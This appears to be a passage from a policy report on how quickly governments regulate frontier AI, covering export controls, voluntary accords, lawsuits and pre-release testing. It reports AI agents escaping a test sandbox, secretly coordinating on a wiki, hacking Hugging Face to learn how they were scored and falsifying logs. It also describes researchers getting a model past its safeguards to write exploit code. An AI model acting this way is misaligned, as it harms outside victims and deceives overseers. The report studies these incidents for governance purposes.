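The agencies issued the rules under existing cybersecurity and data laws, so they did not need a vote in the legislature. They also reused a registration system they had set up in 2022 for recommendation algorithms. A short consultation changed the text. The draft would have made companies ensure that generated content was true and accurate, which no developer of a language model could have guaranteed. The final version calls for effective measures to improve accuracy and exempts models not offered to the public in mainland China.

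Baidu, a Chinese technology company, opened its Ernie chatbot to everyone 16 days after China's rules on generative AI took effect. Until then, users needed an invitation. China had binding rules in place before its main chatbots reached the general public, but neither the EU nor the United States did. The Chinese rules also serve censorship and require generated content to uphold "core socialist values". A government answerable to independent courts and an elected parliament could not copy the whole procedure.

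### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two share an underlying model. Fable, the public version, had strong safeguards against misuse, and Mythos went to a few trusted partners for cyber defence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how researchers at Amazon got Fable to identify software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing and, in one case, to write code to exploit a flaw. The government learned of their report.

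On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, informed Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign staff, access to two of its models, including Mythos. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Two weeks later the Commerce Department let some American organisations use Mythos again. The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

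A new export rule normally begins with a published proposal and a comment period. Lutnick instead used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence and takes effect immediately. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the Commerce Department had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that the letter had not needed the interagency review that licence applications go through.

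Lawyers doubt that the department had the legal authority for what it did. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick cited a regulation on military intelligence users in certain countries but barred all foreign nationals. Also, a person who sends Fable a question receives only an answer, not the model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three opinions in which the department had treated remote use of software as outside export law. Congress was considering a bill to bring such use within the law, which suggests that legislators thought the department lacked this power. Rozenshtein still finds the legal framework plausible on its face. Export law also fits a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, better than it fits access to the model.

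The two sides also disagree about the facts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that the method turned Fable into something like a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow. It said that in its own tests, several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it also reported that the US centre for testing AI, part of the same department that issued the order, agreed that both its old and its new safeguards were extremely strong. The government has not published evidence that would settle the dispute.

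### Licensing without a licensing law

On 2 June, ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order on a voluntary framework for developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. After the action against Anthropic, commentators with very different politics concluded that the United States had licensing anyway. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the framework a de facto preapproval regime. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, reached the same view.

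On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, although it had planned to open the model to everyone. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites an 8 July report that the administration had cleared the company for a broad launch. The government thus delayed a public release by about two weeks without issuing an order. Conner argues that OpenAI could hardly regard the request as optional when the government had just made a competitor withdraw its best models.

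OpenAI may have had other reasons to agree, such as goodwill or its own worries about misuse. But the administration has confirmed part of Conner's argument. When a congressman asked at a hearing how the government could make the next company take part, Kessler replied that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. He also said that more regulation did not mean more national security. The official position is therefore that participation is voluntary, but that a company that declines may face export controls.

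In August, Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish the framework. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an article for the legal website Lawfare, noted in October that the framework was still secret. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who could read it or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments.

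"Licensing" describes the effect well, but the arrangement is less orderly than the word suggests. Unlike applicants for an ordinary licence, developers have no assurance that they can read the criteria or appeal against a refusal. It is also unclear whether the arrangement would survive a legal challenge. Just Security, a law and security website, argued that courts would quickly stop a compulsory scheme that had no plausible basis in statute. The system may therefore last only as long as developers prefer negotiating to suing.

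### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the president. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. The vice president presented the accord as a way of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

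The accord initially lacked official deadlines for its main goals. Officials and company leaders agreed on them only on 3 December, 65 days after the signing, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) adds that board reviews also have a January date. If the companies keep to the timetable, they will have auditors about three months after signing, which is quicker than any law described so far. But hiring an auditor is only the first step, and the auditors will start work before the standards are due.

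Nobody can enforce the accord in court. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding. In July 2023, seven companies, including four of the six that signed the 2026 accord, promised the Biden administration that they would have their models tested internally and externally. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies intended to keep these promises until regulations on the same issues came into force. More than three years later, Congress had still not passed such rules. Pledges can serve as a stopgap while legislators work, but they can also make the lack of regulation easier to tolerate.

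### California's suit

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating after the attack and sued the company on 16 November. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

The suit relies partly on the law of public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the public at large and is far older than AI. Bonta argues that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled people about their safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI answers that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found, and that it has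 strengthened its safeguards and published independent reports since the attack.

Bonta was able to act under a broad old law even though it was doubtful whether SB 53 covered the incident. But courts have little experience applying nuisance law to an AI agent's behaviour, so neither side can be confident of the outcome. Bonta took almost four months to file, and OpenAI does not have to change anything unless it settles or a judge rules against it.

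### What made action fast

These governments may have acted quickly because a power already existed, one official could use it, and the action addressed only a few companies. Italy's order meets all three conditions. The order to Anthropic does too, although the power may not have extended as far as the official who used it believed. The EU's information requests also fit fairly well, and they went out 22 days after its powers began. Its ban on nudification apps, however, had to pass through the legislature and took over ten months.

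China is a counterexample, since seven agencies there wrote new rules for a whole industry in about four months. A government can therefore regulate many companies quickly if it does not need a parliament's consent. The accord does not fit the pattern either, because no official used a legal power. The companies agreed to it quickly because they risked little by signing.

California's suit meets all three conditions and has had the least effect so far. The attorney general could decide alone to sue, but only a judge can impose a remedy. In Italy and Washington, the order took effect before any review. That difference explains more of the variation than the number of companies does. It also suggests that a legislature that wanted fast action would have to provide a power to impose temporary restrictions before a full investigation or trial.

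Even a power like this has no effect unless officials use it. In October 2025 the chairs of four congressional committees asked the Commerce Department's export control bureau to use another of its existing powers against high-risk technologies, including chipmaking equipment. At the July hearing, a congressman complained that it had still not acted. S&P Global also cites an estimate that the bureau had not added a company to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. The same agency that moved against Anthropic within days was slow elsewhere. Because this section collects fast cases, it leaves out most inaction of this kind.

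Compliance was also easy because the companies ran the models on computers they controlled. OpenAI could block a country, and Anthropic could switch off a model the same evening. Neither government had to find and stop individual users. A similar order would achieve much less against a model whose weights people had already downloaded.

### The costs of speed

Lutnick's letter to Anthropic did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), and the public learned its wording from a leak. Acting quickly did not require secrecy, since Italy's regulator published its order and its grounds within a day. Secrecy is harder to defend when the government has quarrelled with the company before. The Defense Department had been trying to exclude Anthropic as a "supply chain risk", and Defense Secretary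 Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the export controls. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* raised the suspicion that the order was meant to hurt the company. Publishing a reason would have made that suspicion easier to test.

Review was also weak. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer, sued on 23 June to have the order cancelled (The Next Web, 2026). Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which left little time for a court to decide the disputed meaning of "export". A short emergency order can therefore have most of its effect, good or bad, before a judge examines it. Italy's procedure had at least one internal check, because the board had to consider the president's decision within days.

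Orders that one official can issue are also easy to withdraw. This helps when the order was a mistake, and it is the corrigibility that Collingridge recommended, but little may remain afterwards. In Italy, the authority kept its legal powers over OpenAI and later used them to fine the company. In the American case, mostly promises remained. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, share information about new ways around its safeguards, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials to lift the controls, so other developers could not tell what would satisfy them.

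Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States lacks both a standard process for judging such risks and proportionate remedies. A narrower order might have required Anthropic to block the reported method by a fixed date. Anthropic trained a new filter that stops the method more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests.

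### Aim and timing

Whether the order to Anthropic was worth its cost depends heavily on what other models could do. Suppose that suspending a model costs its users and developer $20 million a day, or $360 million over 18 days, and would prevent an attack costing $10 billion. The suspension is then worthwhile if the chance of the attack exceeds 3.6%. If nine out of ten potential attackers could use another model, the suspension prevents only a tenth of the expected damage, and the threshold rises to 36%. These figures are invented, but they show why Anthropic's claim about less capable models matters. If the claim is right, the government suspended the wrong model or should have acted against several.

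The fast actions also mostly came after the event that prompted them. Italy restricted ChatGPT four months after its release and after the data breach. California sued over an attack that had already happened. The order to Anthropic may have come before any serious misuse of Fable, but the company had already deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The US government had helped test the model's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

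## What governments can see and stop before a model is released

A frontier model usually exists for months before customers can use it. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it (Pistillo 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*). A government that gained access 30 days before the launch would have missed the first five months. The table compares what five governments can learn and do before and at release.

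| Government | During training | Internal deployment and testing | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Developers must notify the Commission of the most advanced models | Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies | No approval needed, but the Commission can restrict or recall a model |
| US federal government | No general duty to notify | Access by agreement | Voluntary access up to 30 days before release |
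| California | Large developers publish safety plans | Summaries of risk assessments and reports of some serious incidents | Public report on each new model, but no power to block it |
| Britain | Whatever developers share | Access by agreement | No power to block |
| China | No filing for models not offered to the public | No filing for models not offered to the public | Security assessment and registration for public services that could influence opinion |

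### From training to limited release

The EU requires the earliest notice. Developers must tell the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. WilmerHale's *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union’s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives the deadline as two weeks. It also says a developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk even though the model passes the computing threshold. Since developers plan their computing budgets in advance, the notice could arrive before training ends. Officials would then know that a powerful model is coming but not what it will be able to do, which the developer learns only by testing.

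The American framework of June 2026 counts its 30 days back from release, so the period never begins for a model that a company never releases. Officials may still hear about some models earlier through informal contacts. California's SB 53 explicitly covers internal deployment. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis, describes Illinois as going further by naming development as a trigger for regulation and requiring annual outside audits. But the main disclosure duties in both states still begin at deployment.

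Britain's AI Security Institute depends on agreements with developers and has no power to require access to their models. Voluntary access varies by company, as the EU found before its own powers took effect. In May 2026, OpenAI offered the European Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic had held four or five meetings with officials without discussing access, according to Landauro (2026), *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models*. A spokesman said the Commission would ensure access to Anthropic's Mythos model, if needed, once its powers began in August (IAPP, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*).

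China's rules control the release of AI services to the public. They don't cover internal use, so a company can train, test and use a model internally without filing anything under them. China can also learn from failures through mandatory incident reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that in July 2025 only China and the EU required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI.

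With a limited release, a model can be in use in one country while officials elsewhere have no right to examine it. The law firm Weil, in *Are you a GPAI model provider*, advises American developers who want to avoid the EU AI Act to exclude use in the EU in their contracts. A developer could therefore give a powerful model to dozens of American companies for months before European law applied to it.

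### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran them with reduced safeguards but tried to keep the AI agents off the internet and away from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored.

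Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), with two exceptions. The June alert appears in The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, and Hugging Face's report to law enforcement appears in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

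| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff decide not to stop the test |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI's security team opens an incident |
| 8 July | OpenAI has repaired the affected system and resumes testing |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
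| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack, which it has reported to law enforcement, without knowing who is responsible |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the attack to its own test |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

There is no public sign that any government knew about the escapes in May and June. Law enforcement knew by 16 July that someone had attacked Hugging Face, but not who. OpenAI told the Commission before it told the public, according to Foo (2026). It probably did so no more than a day earlier, since it had made the connection only the day before its announcement. Anthropic disclosed its own three break-ins nine days later.

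Information also moved slowly within OpenAI. The company says the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board that another team had seen in late May. A legal duty to report incidents would not have solved this by itself, because the people responsible for reporting have to hear of a problem first. Outside researchers discovered the wiki that OpenAI's agents had used as a message board, making about 18,000 posts over two months, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

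METR's investigation confirms much of what happened in July, but not the earlier events. OpenAI invited the investigators, set the scope and could remove non-public information, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report says so. The investigators focused on 7 to 13 July and did not look into the incidents during training, so the account of May and June comes from OpenAI alone. METR also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the records it evaluated, all on a small scale. A regulator that demands a company's logs therefore cannot assume they are complete and accurate.

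### Which rule applied

The EU Act came closest to covering the incident. Its duty to report serious incidents is in Article 55, and the EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets a deadline of five days for cybersecurity breaches. But three provisions cast doubt on whether the duty applied:

- The definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.
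- Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service.
- The duties in Article 55 concern models that are already on the market.

Legislators wanted to avoid burdening research, and in 2021 an unreleased model seemed unlikely to hurt anyone outside the laboratory. Anselm Küsters of the Centre for European Policy, a German think tank, concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in probably falls outside the reporting rules. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue instead that OpenAI had to report it, but that future incidents may not have to be reported. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model they never release is exempt.

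The simplest argument for coverage is that GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack. OpenAI had been offering GPT-5.6 to selected partners since 26 June, so if any of them were in the EU, the model was on the European market. But this argument would leave a large gap, because OpenAI might have had no duty to report the same attack if only its research model had been involved.

Another argument relies on the code of practice, which tells developers to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. Pistillo separates this duty from the question of internal deployment. The duty prevents developers from ignoring the risks of a model they plan to sell until its release, but it does not settle what happens with a model that never goes on sale.

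Pistillo, who works for the safety organisation Apollo Research, also argues that internal deployment can itself bring an AI system under the Act, which covers systems that a company puts into service "for own use in the Union". On this reading, the Act exempts only tests before internal deployment and internal systems that the company developed and uses solely for scientific research. The Act would then cover a model that handles a developer's legal or personnel work in Europe, but probably not a research model under test in America.

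The Commission's guidance is narrower. As Weil summarises it, a general-purpose model that a company uses only internally is out of scope unless it is essential for providing a product or service, or affects people's rights. A model that writes much of the code for a company's commercial products might count as essential. Developers could dispute this for years, and only a court can settle it.

The uncertainty weakens the Commission's position with OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin reports that the Commission is asking whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, while lawyers argue that the research exemption covers testing. Their argument gives developers serious legal grounds to resist a fine.

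Even a clear duty to report might have achieved little in July. If the five-day reporting period had started with the alert of 27 June, a report would have reached Brussels by 2 July, nine days before the attack. But it is doubtful that the events in June counted as a reportable breach, and the Commission still had no enforcement powers.

American law left similar doubts. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), New York and Illinois define a reportable incident in the same words as California's SB 53, so the doubts about that law extend to all three states. Arnold and Llerena object that officials often need a report to find out whether a model deceived its developer or made a catastrophe more likely. When the laws do require a report, it needs little more than a date and a short summary.

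States could use their general powers to investigate afterwards. The Next Web reports that 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its documents and that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. Officials can use such powers to establish what went wrong, but they would have had to know about the test to use them beforehand.

### What 30 days allow

Even if each evaluation takes one to two weeks, a well-staffed tester could run several in parallel and finish within 30 days. If setup takes three days, the tests take 14, and checking and writing up the results takes four, the developer has nine days left before the planned launch to fix any problem. A repair that took 18 days, the length of time Anthropic's models were off the market in June, would end nine days after that launch date, and the repaired model would still need to be tested.

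The American framework also allows "up to" 30 days, so a developer may give less. Ten days might not be long enough for a single evaluation. The developer may still be changing the model during this time, in which case the tested version will never reach customers.

Unexpected behaviour takes longer to understand. METR's team of three began work at OpenAI on 29 July and published its report 28 days later, on 26 August. The investigators worked on the premises for six days and spent about $400,000 worth of computing credits on a single week of activity. There were over a thousand very long records, so they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. At that pace, a 30-day window would allow one such investigation and leave almost no time to act on its findings.

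METR also says independent investigators need to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A tester who can only send a model questions and read its answers would learn much less.

Rare behaviour is hard to find in 30 days. If a model does something dangerous once in 1,000 runs, a tester who makes 500 runs has about a 39% chance of seeing it. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 runs. Even 3,000 runs may not reveal behaviour like that at Hugging Face, which developed among many agents running at once on shared systems. A tester who runs agents one at a time would never see it. Although a bad result is good evidence of danger, 30 days of testing without one is therefore only weak evidence that the model is safe.

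What happens after a bad result depends on the government. China can withhold registration, which keeps a chatbot from the public. The Commission can use its powers under the AI Act, which extend to a recall. Britain can warn the developer, publish its findings or tell other governments. The White House can ask for a delay, as it did with GPT-5.6, or try export controls again. Congress has not created a clearer power. Representative Ted Lieu introduced a kill-switch bill after the break-in but could not attract enough interest, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), which summarizes New York Times reporting.

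Most of these measures keep a product from customers, so they don't affect a model that only its developer uses. A recall, for example, would not have affected OpenAI's research model. After the attack, OpenAI locked away the model's weights and delayed other training runs without a government order.

### Open weights

Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can download and run it. The developer can delete the files from its page, but it cannot delete other people's copies. If 10,000 people download a model and 99% of them obey an order to destroy it, 100 copies remain, and each owner can make more. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and they do not have to install a safer version.

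Even the order to Anthropic, which came three days after release, would have been too late if the company had published the weights. A power to recall an open-weight model after publication would achieve very little, so the last chance to intervene effectively is just before it is published.

Testing before release is worth more for open-weight models because their developers cannot switch them off afterward. Suppose a 30-day delay costs $150 million ($5 million a day), a dangerous model would cause $10 billion of damage, and the tests have a 50% chance of detecting the danger and stopping the release. For an open-weight model, the delay pays for itself if the probability of danger exceeds 3%. If the developer could switch the model off in time to avoid 80% of the damage, testing before release could prevent only the remaining 20%, and the threshold would rise to 15%. These figures are invented,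 but the threshold is lower whenever a release is harder to reverse, other things being equal.

Publishing weights also has benefits, which this calculation counts only as losses from delay. Outside researchers can study the model in detail, and small companies can adapt it without depending on a large supplier. A government that delays publication for a month loses only that month's benefits, but it cannot reverse publication. That favours a short delay but not a permanent ban, and the argument is weaker if equally capable open models are already available. OpenAI expects open models to soon be about as capable as the models in the July attack.

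A national rule has limited effect because a developer in another country can publish weights that anyone can download. A government that delays its own companies' models may therefore only change which model attackers use.

### The case for starting earlier

The July attack is the clearest evidence that rules should start at training or internal deployment. It harmed an outside company before the model mainly responsible had any customers. Arnold and Llerena expect more such cases, because developers will usually be the first to use their best models and may run them with fewer safeguards than the public versions. They also expect the gap between internal and public models to widen as AI speeds up research. If the gap widens, a government that sees only released models will know less and less about what the best ones can do.

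Pistillo adds that companies may use internal models to design later ones. The EU's code already lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Testing a model for that ability just before release would be late, because the developer may already have used it to build the next model.

In aviation, Küsters points out, independent accident investigators cover test flights as well as certified aircraft, because a crash during a test can still kill people and teach the industry something. This precedent supports investigating incidents during tests more than it supports approving every test in advance. Aircraft also take off from known places, while a developer can start thousands of agents without anyone outside noticing.

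### Cost, secrecy and false alarms

The reporting burden is a serious objection because developers train many experimental models, most of which nobody will sell. Reporting on each one would overwhelm a small office. Arnold and Llerena suggest regular reports instead, which METR also favours because they remove the incentive to rush an assessment before a launch. Broad rules could also affect people far from the frontier. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that academics who publish models or code alongside their papers may already face liability under the EU Act, despite its exemption for research. A high computing threshold would exempt almost all of these academics.

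Reports on unreleased models would contain trade secrets and perhaps details of unfixed software flaws, so a government archive of them would be an attractive target for spies. Strict confidentiality reduces that risk but can make the information useless. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict officials from passing on what they learn about companies' internal use of models, because a federal agency is often better placed to act on a threat to national security. The EU AI Act does allow the Commission to share information with other countries under confidentiality agreements.

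Companies may also stop looking for problems if finding one creates legal trouble. METR admits that its own judgement calls were affected by a similar concern, that a harsh report could discourage developers from inviting investigators again. The Commission tries to reduce the fear of legal trouble by stating that an incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Arnold and Llerena propose minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that a company cannot avoid reporting a danger by declining to test for it.

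False alarms are a problem even for the developer. Küsters argues that a warning sign investigators easily recognise in one record may be useless as an alarm across millions. Suppose 100 of a company's million agent runs involve a real escape. A monitor that catches 90% of the escapes and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other runs would produce 90 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones. Only one alert in 12 would be real, so staff who dismissed each one would usually be right, even if they were wrong on 27 June.

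These false alarms are a much stronger objection to early rules that let governments block training than to rules that require developers to disclose serious incidents during it. If every alert halted training, the false ones would cost developers a lot of money, and officials would soon face pressure to ignore alerts. If an alert only led to a short report and a few questions, even 11 false alarms for each real one might be acceptable.

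## Rules designed to shorten the delay

Earlier reporting by developers helps only if officials act on the reports. Legislators and scholars have suggested several ways to speed up the official response, from voluntary codes to rules that take effect automatically when an agency misses a deadline. Governments already use some of these methods for AI, but others exist only in drafts and essays.

### Measuring the delay

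A government cannot tell whether a reform has made it faster unless it measures the delay. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, suggests how to do so for robots and other machines that combine AI with a physical body. Liu worries that robots will take over tasks within jobs, such as moving goods around a warehouse, before employment statistics show any change. The proposal separates three periods:

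- **Reporting latency** is the time before officials have reliable information about a deployment or its effects.
- **Institutional response time** runs from a verified signal to a substantive response.
- **Adjustment time** runs from a measurable effect on wages, hours or jobs to the arrival of help for the workers or regions affected.

A substantive response must change an enforceable obligation, open a formal review, or fund or deliver help. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count.

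The first two measures can also be applied to the European Commission's handling of the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents broke in on 11 July 2026 and the company told the public on 21 July, so reporting latency was about ten days. Counted from late May, when an OpenAI team first saw agents reaching the internet without permission, it was about eight weeks. Reuters reported that the Commission heard before the public did. But Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business news service Yicai (2026). Whichever account is right, the reporting latency hardly changes, because OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in only on 20 July.

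The response time depends on which step counts as substantive:

| Step by the Commission | Date in 2026 | Days after 21 July |
|---|---|---|
| First formal requests for information, recipients not named | 24 August | 34 |
| Formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic | October | 72 to 102 |
| Formal investigation | Not yet open on 4 December | More than 136 |

The October requests are the earliest formal step that clearly concerned OpenAI, so the response time was 10 to 15 weeks. The Commission could not have used its powers during the first 12 days of that period because those powers began on 2 August.

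An agency could game this measure by verifying signals slowly, since timing starts only after verification, or by opening a formal review and then neglecting it. Response times leave out unreported incidents, so Liu wants governments to also record what share of deployments their reporting rules cover.

### Codes of practice

Soft law consists of standards, codes and pledges that shape conduct but that courts cannot directly enforce. It saves time because no legislature has to vote on it. In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Gary Marchant recalls that some experts insisted 15 years earlier that only binding law could govern nanotechnology. When he wrote, the United States still had no law specific to nanotechnology.

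Marchant and a colleague collected 634 soft-law programmes on AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that their commitments were met. The more effective programmes had legitimacy and some form of indirect enforcement. For example, leading journals will not publish stem cell research unless the scientists show they followed agreed standards. Marchant admits that AI is harder, because companies would have to give up profits to follow some guidelines.

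The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is soft law backed by a statute, the AI Act. Developers can follow its chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security to show that they comply with the Act. *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook* (Jackson, 2025) reports that the EU planned to release the code on 2 May 2025 and published it on 10 July. The code was 69 days late but came out 23 days before the duties it explains began to apply.

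Euronews (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to prove in another way that it meets the AI Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and included "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025)).

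Meta still has to obey the Act, so by refusing to sign the code it mainly lost an easy way to show compliance. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) adds that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Marchant found this kind of indirect enforcement effective, but these incentives exist only because the EU had already spent more than three years passing a law. The code also came much closer to its deadline than the technical standards for high-risk uses did.

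It is less clear whether the code changed what developers do. OpenAI signed it a year before its agents attacked Hugging Face. More than 180 organisations signed a later EU code on labelling AI-generated content, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Labelling concerns many more companies than frontier safety does and probably costs them less, so a long list of signatories is weak evidence that a code requires much.

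Codes without legal backing have weaker support. In September 2026, ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, and other organisations told Senate leaders that voluntary commitments go only as far as technology companies allow. They asked for binding standards set by the government and compulsory, independent audits.

### Broad duties with adjustable details

A legislature can also write a general duty once and let an agency update the details, so it doesn't have to pass a new law each time the technology changes. Senate negotiators were considering a law of this general type in September 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that they wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models.

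The amount of computing power that brings a model under the law is the detail most likely to need updating. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years and fall below a fixed threshold of 10²⁶. California's vetoed bill would have let an agency update the threshold, but SB 53 leaves that to legislators.

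Lowering the number would not solve the whole problem. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) points out that much recent progress came from further training after the main run and from letting models compute for longer when they answer. In the UK institute's hacking tests, raising the token limit alone made the best models' time horizon seven times as long. An agency therefore needs the power to change what it measures as well as the number.

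Giving an agency that much discretion has become riskier in the United States. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, notes that the Supreme Court has told judges to stop deferring to agencies' reading of the law and has let the president fire the heads of most independent agencies. A vague duty gives companies more to dispute in court and a president more room to weaken enforcement. Kornbluh therefore wants Congress to write specific, mandatory duties. Such duties would be harder to evade but would go out of date sooner. Congress could reduce this problem by writing the duty into law and requiring the agency to review the threshold, while letting the agency set the threshold's value.

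Governments can act without new legislation by relying on old laws, as the Commerce Department did with export controls. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) compares this to the shortcuts programmers take to meet a deadline, which make later changes harder. Ramzanali and Lenhart would prefer Congress to set up an expert agency with rules on safety testing, competition and data. That might work better in the long run, but it would be one of the slowest options to start.

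### Automatic triggers

With a trigger, legislators decide in advance what will happen if a model reaches a certain level or a specified event occurs. Xavier suggests that dangerous capabilities, patterns of incidents or signs of misuse should automatically lead to tighter access, independent review or suspension. Deciding in advance shortens the time officials spend arguing about whether to act.

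The EU AI Act's computing threshold for systemic risk is a simple rule of this kind that is already in force. Some developers' own safety frameworks also set conditions for adding safeguards, but Xavier reports that there is little evidence of how well such voluntary frameworks work. Liu gives the example of a review that might start if robots' operating hours in a group of warehouses rose by more than 20% in a year while people's hours on the same tasks fell by more than 10%. Liu stresses that nobody has tested these thresholds.

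Triggers based on capability can remove the delay in deciding whether to act, but regulators still need good measurements to know when a model has crossed the threshold. Suppose a law imposed extra safeguards on models with a hacking time horizon of at least eight hours. In the UK institute's study, the best models would have crossed that threshold under the high token limit but reached only a quarter of it under the low one. At the 4.7-month doubling time the institute had estimated with the low limit, a regulator testing under that limit would notice about nine months late.

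Events are easier to recognise than a model's capabilities. A rule could require an outside investigation whenever a developer's agents enter another organisation's computers without permission, and officials would not have to prove how capable the model was. But such a rule would come too late to protect the first victim, and it would depend on the developer noticing and reporting the event.

### Deadlines with default rules

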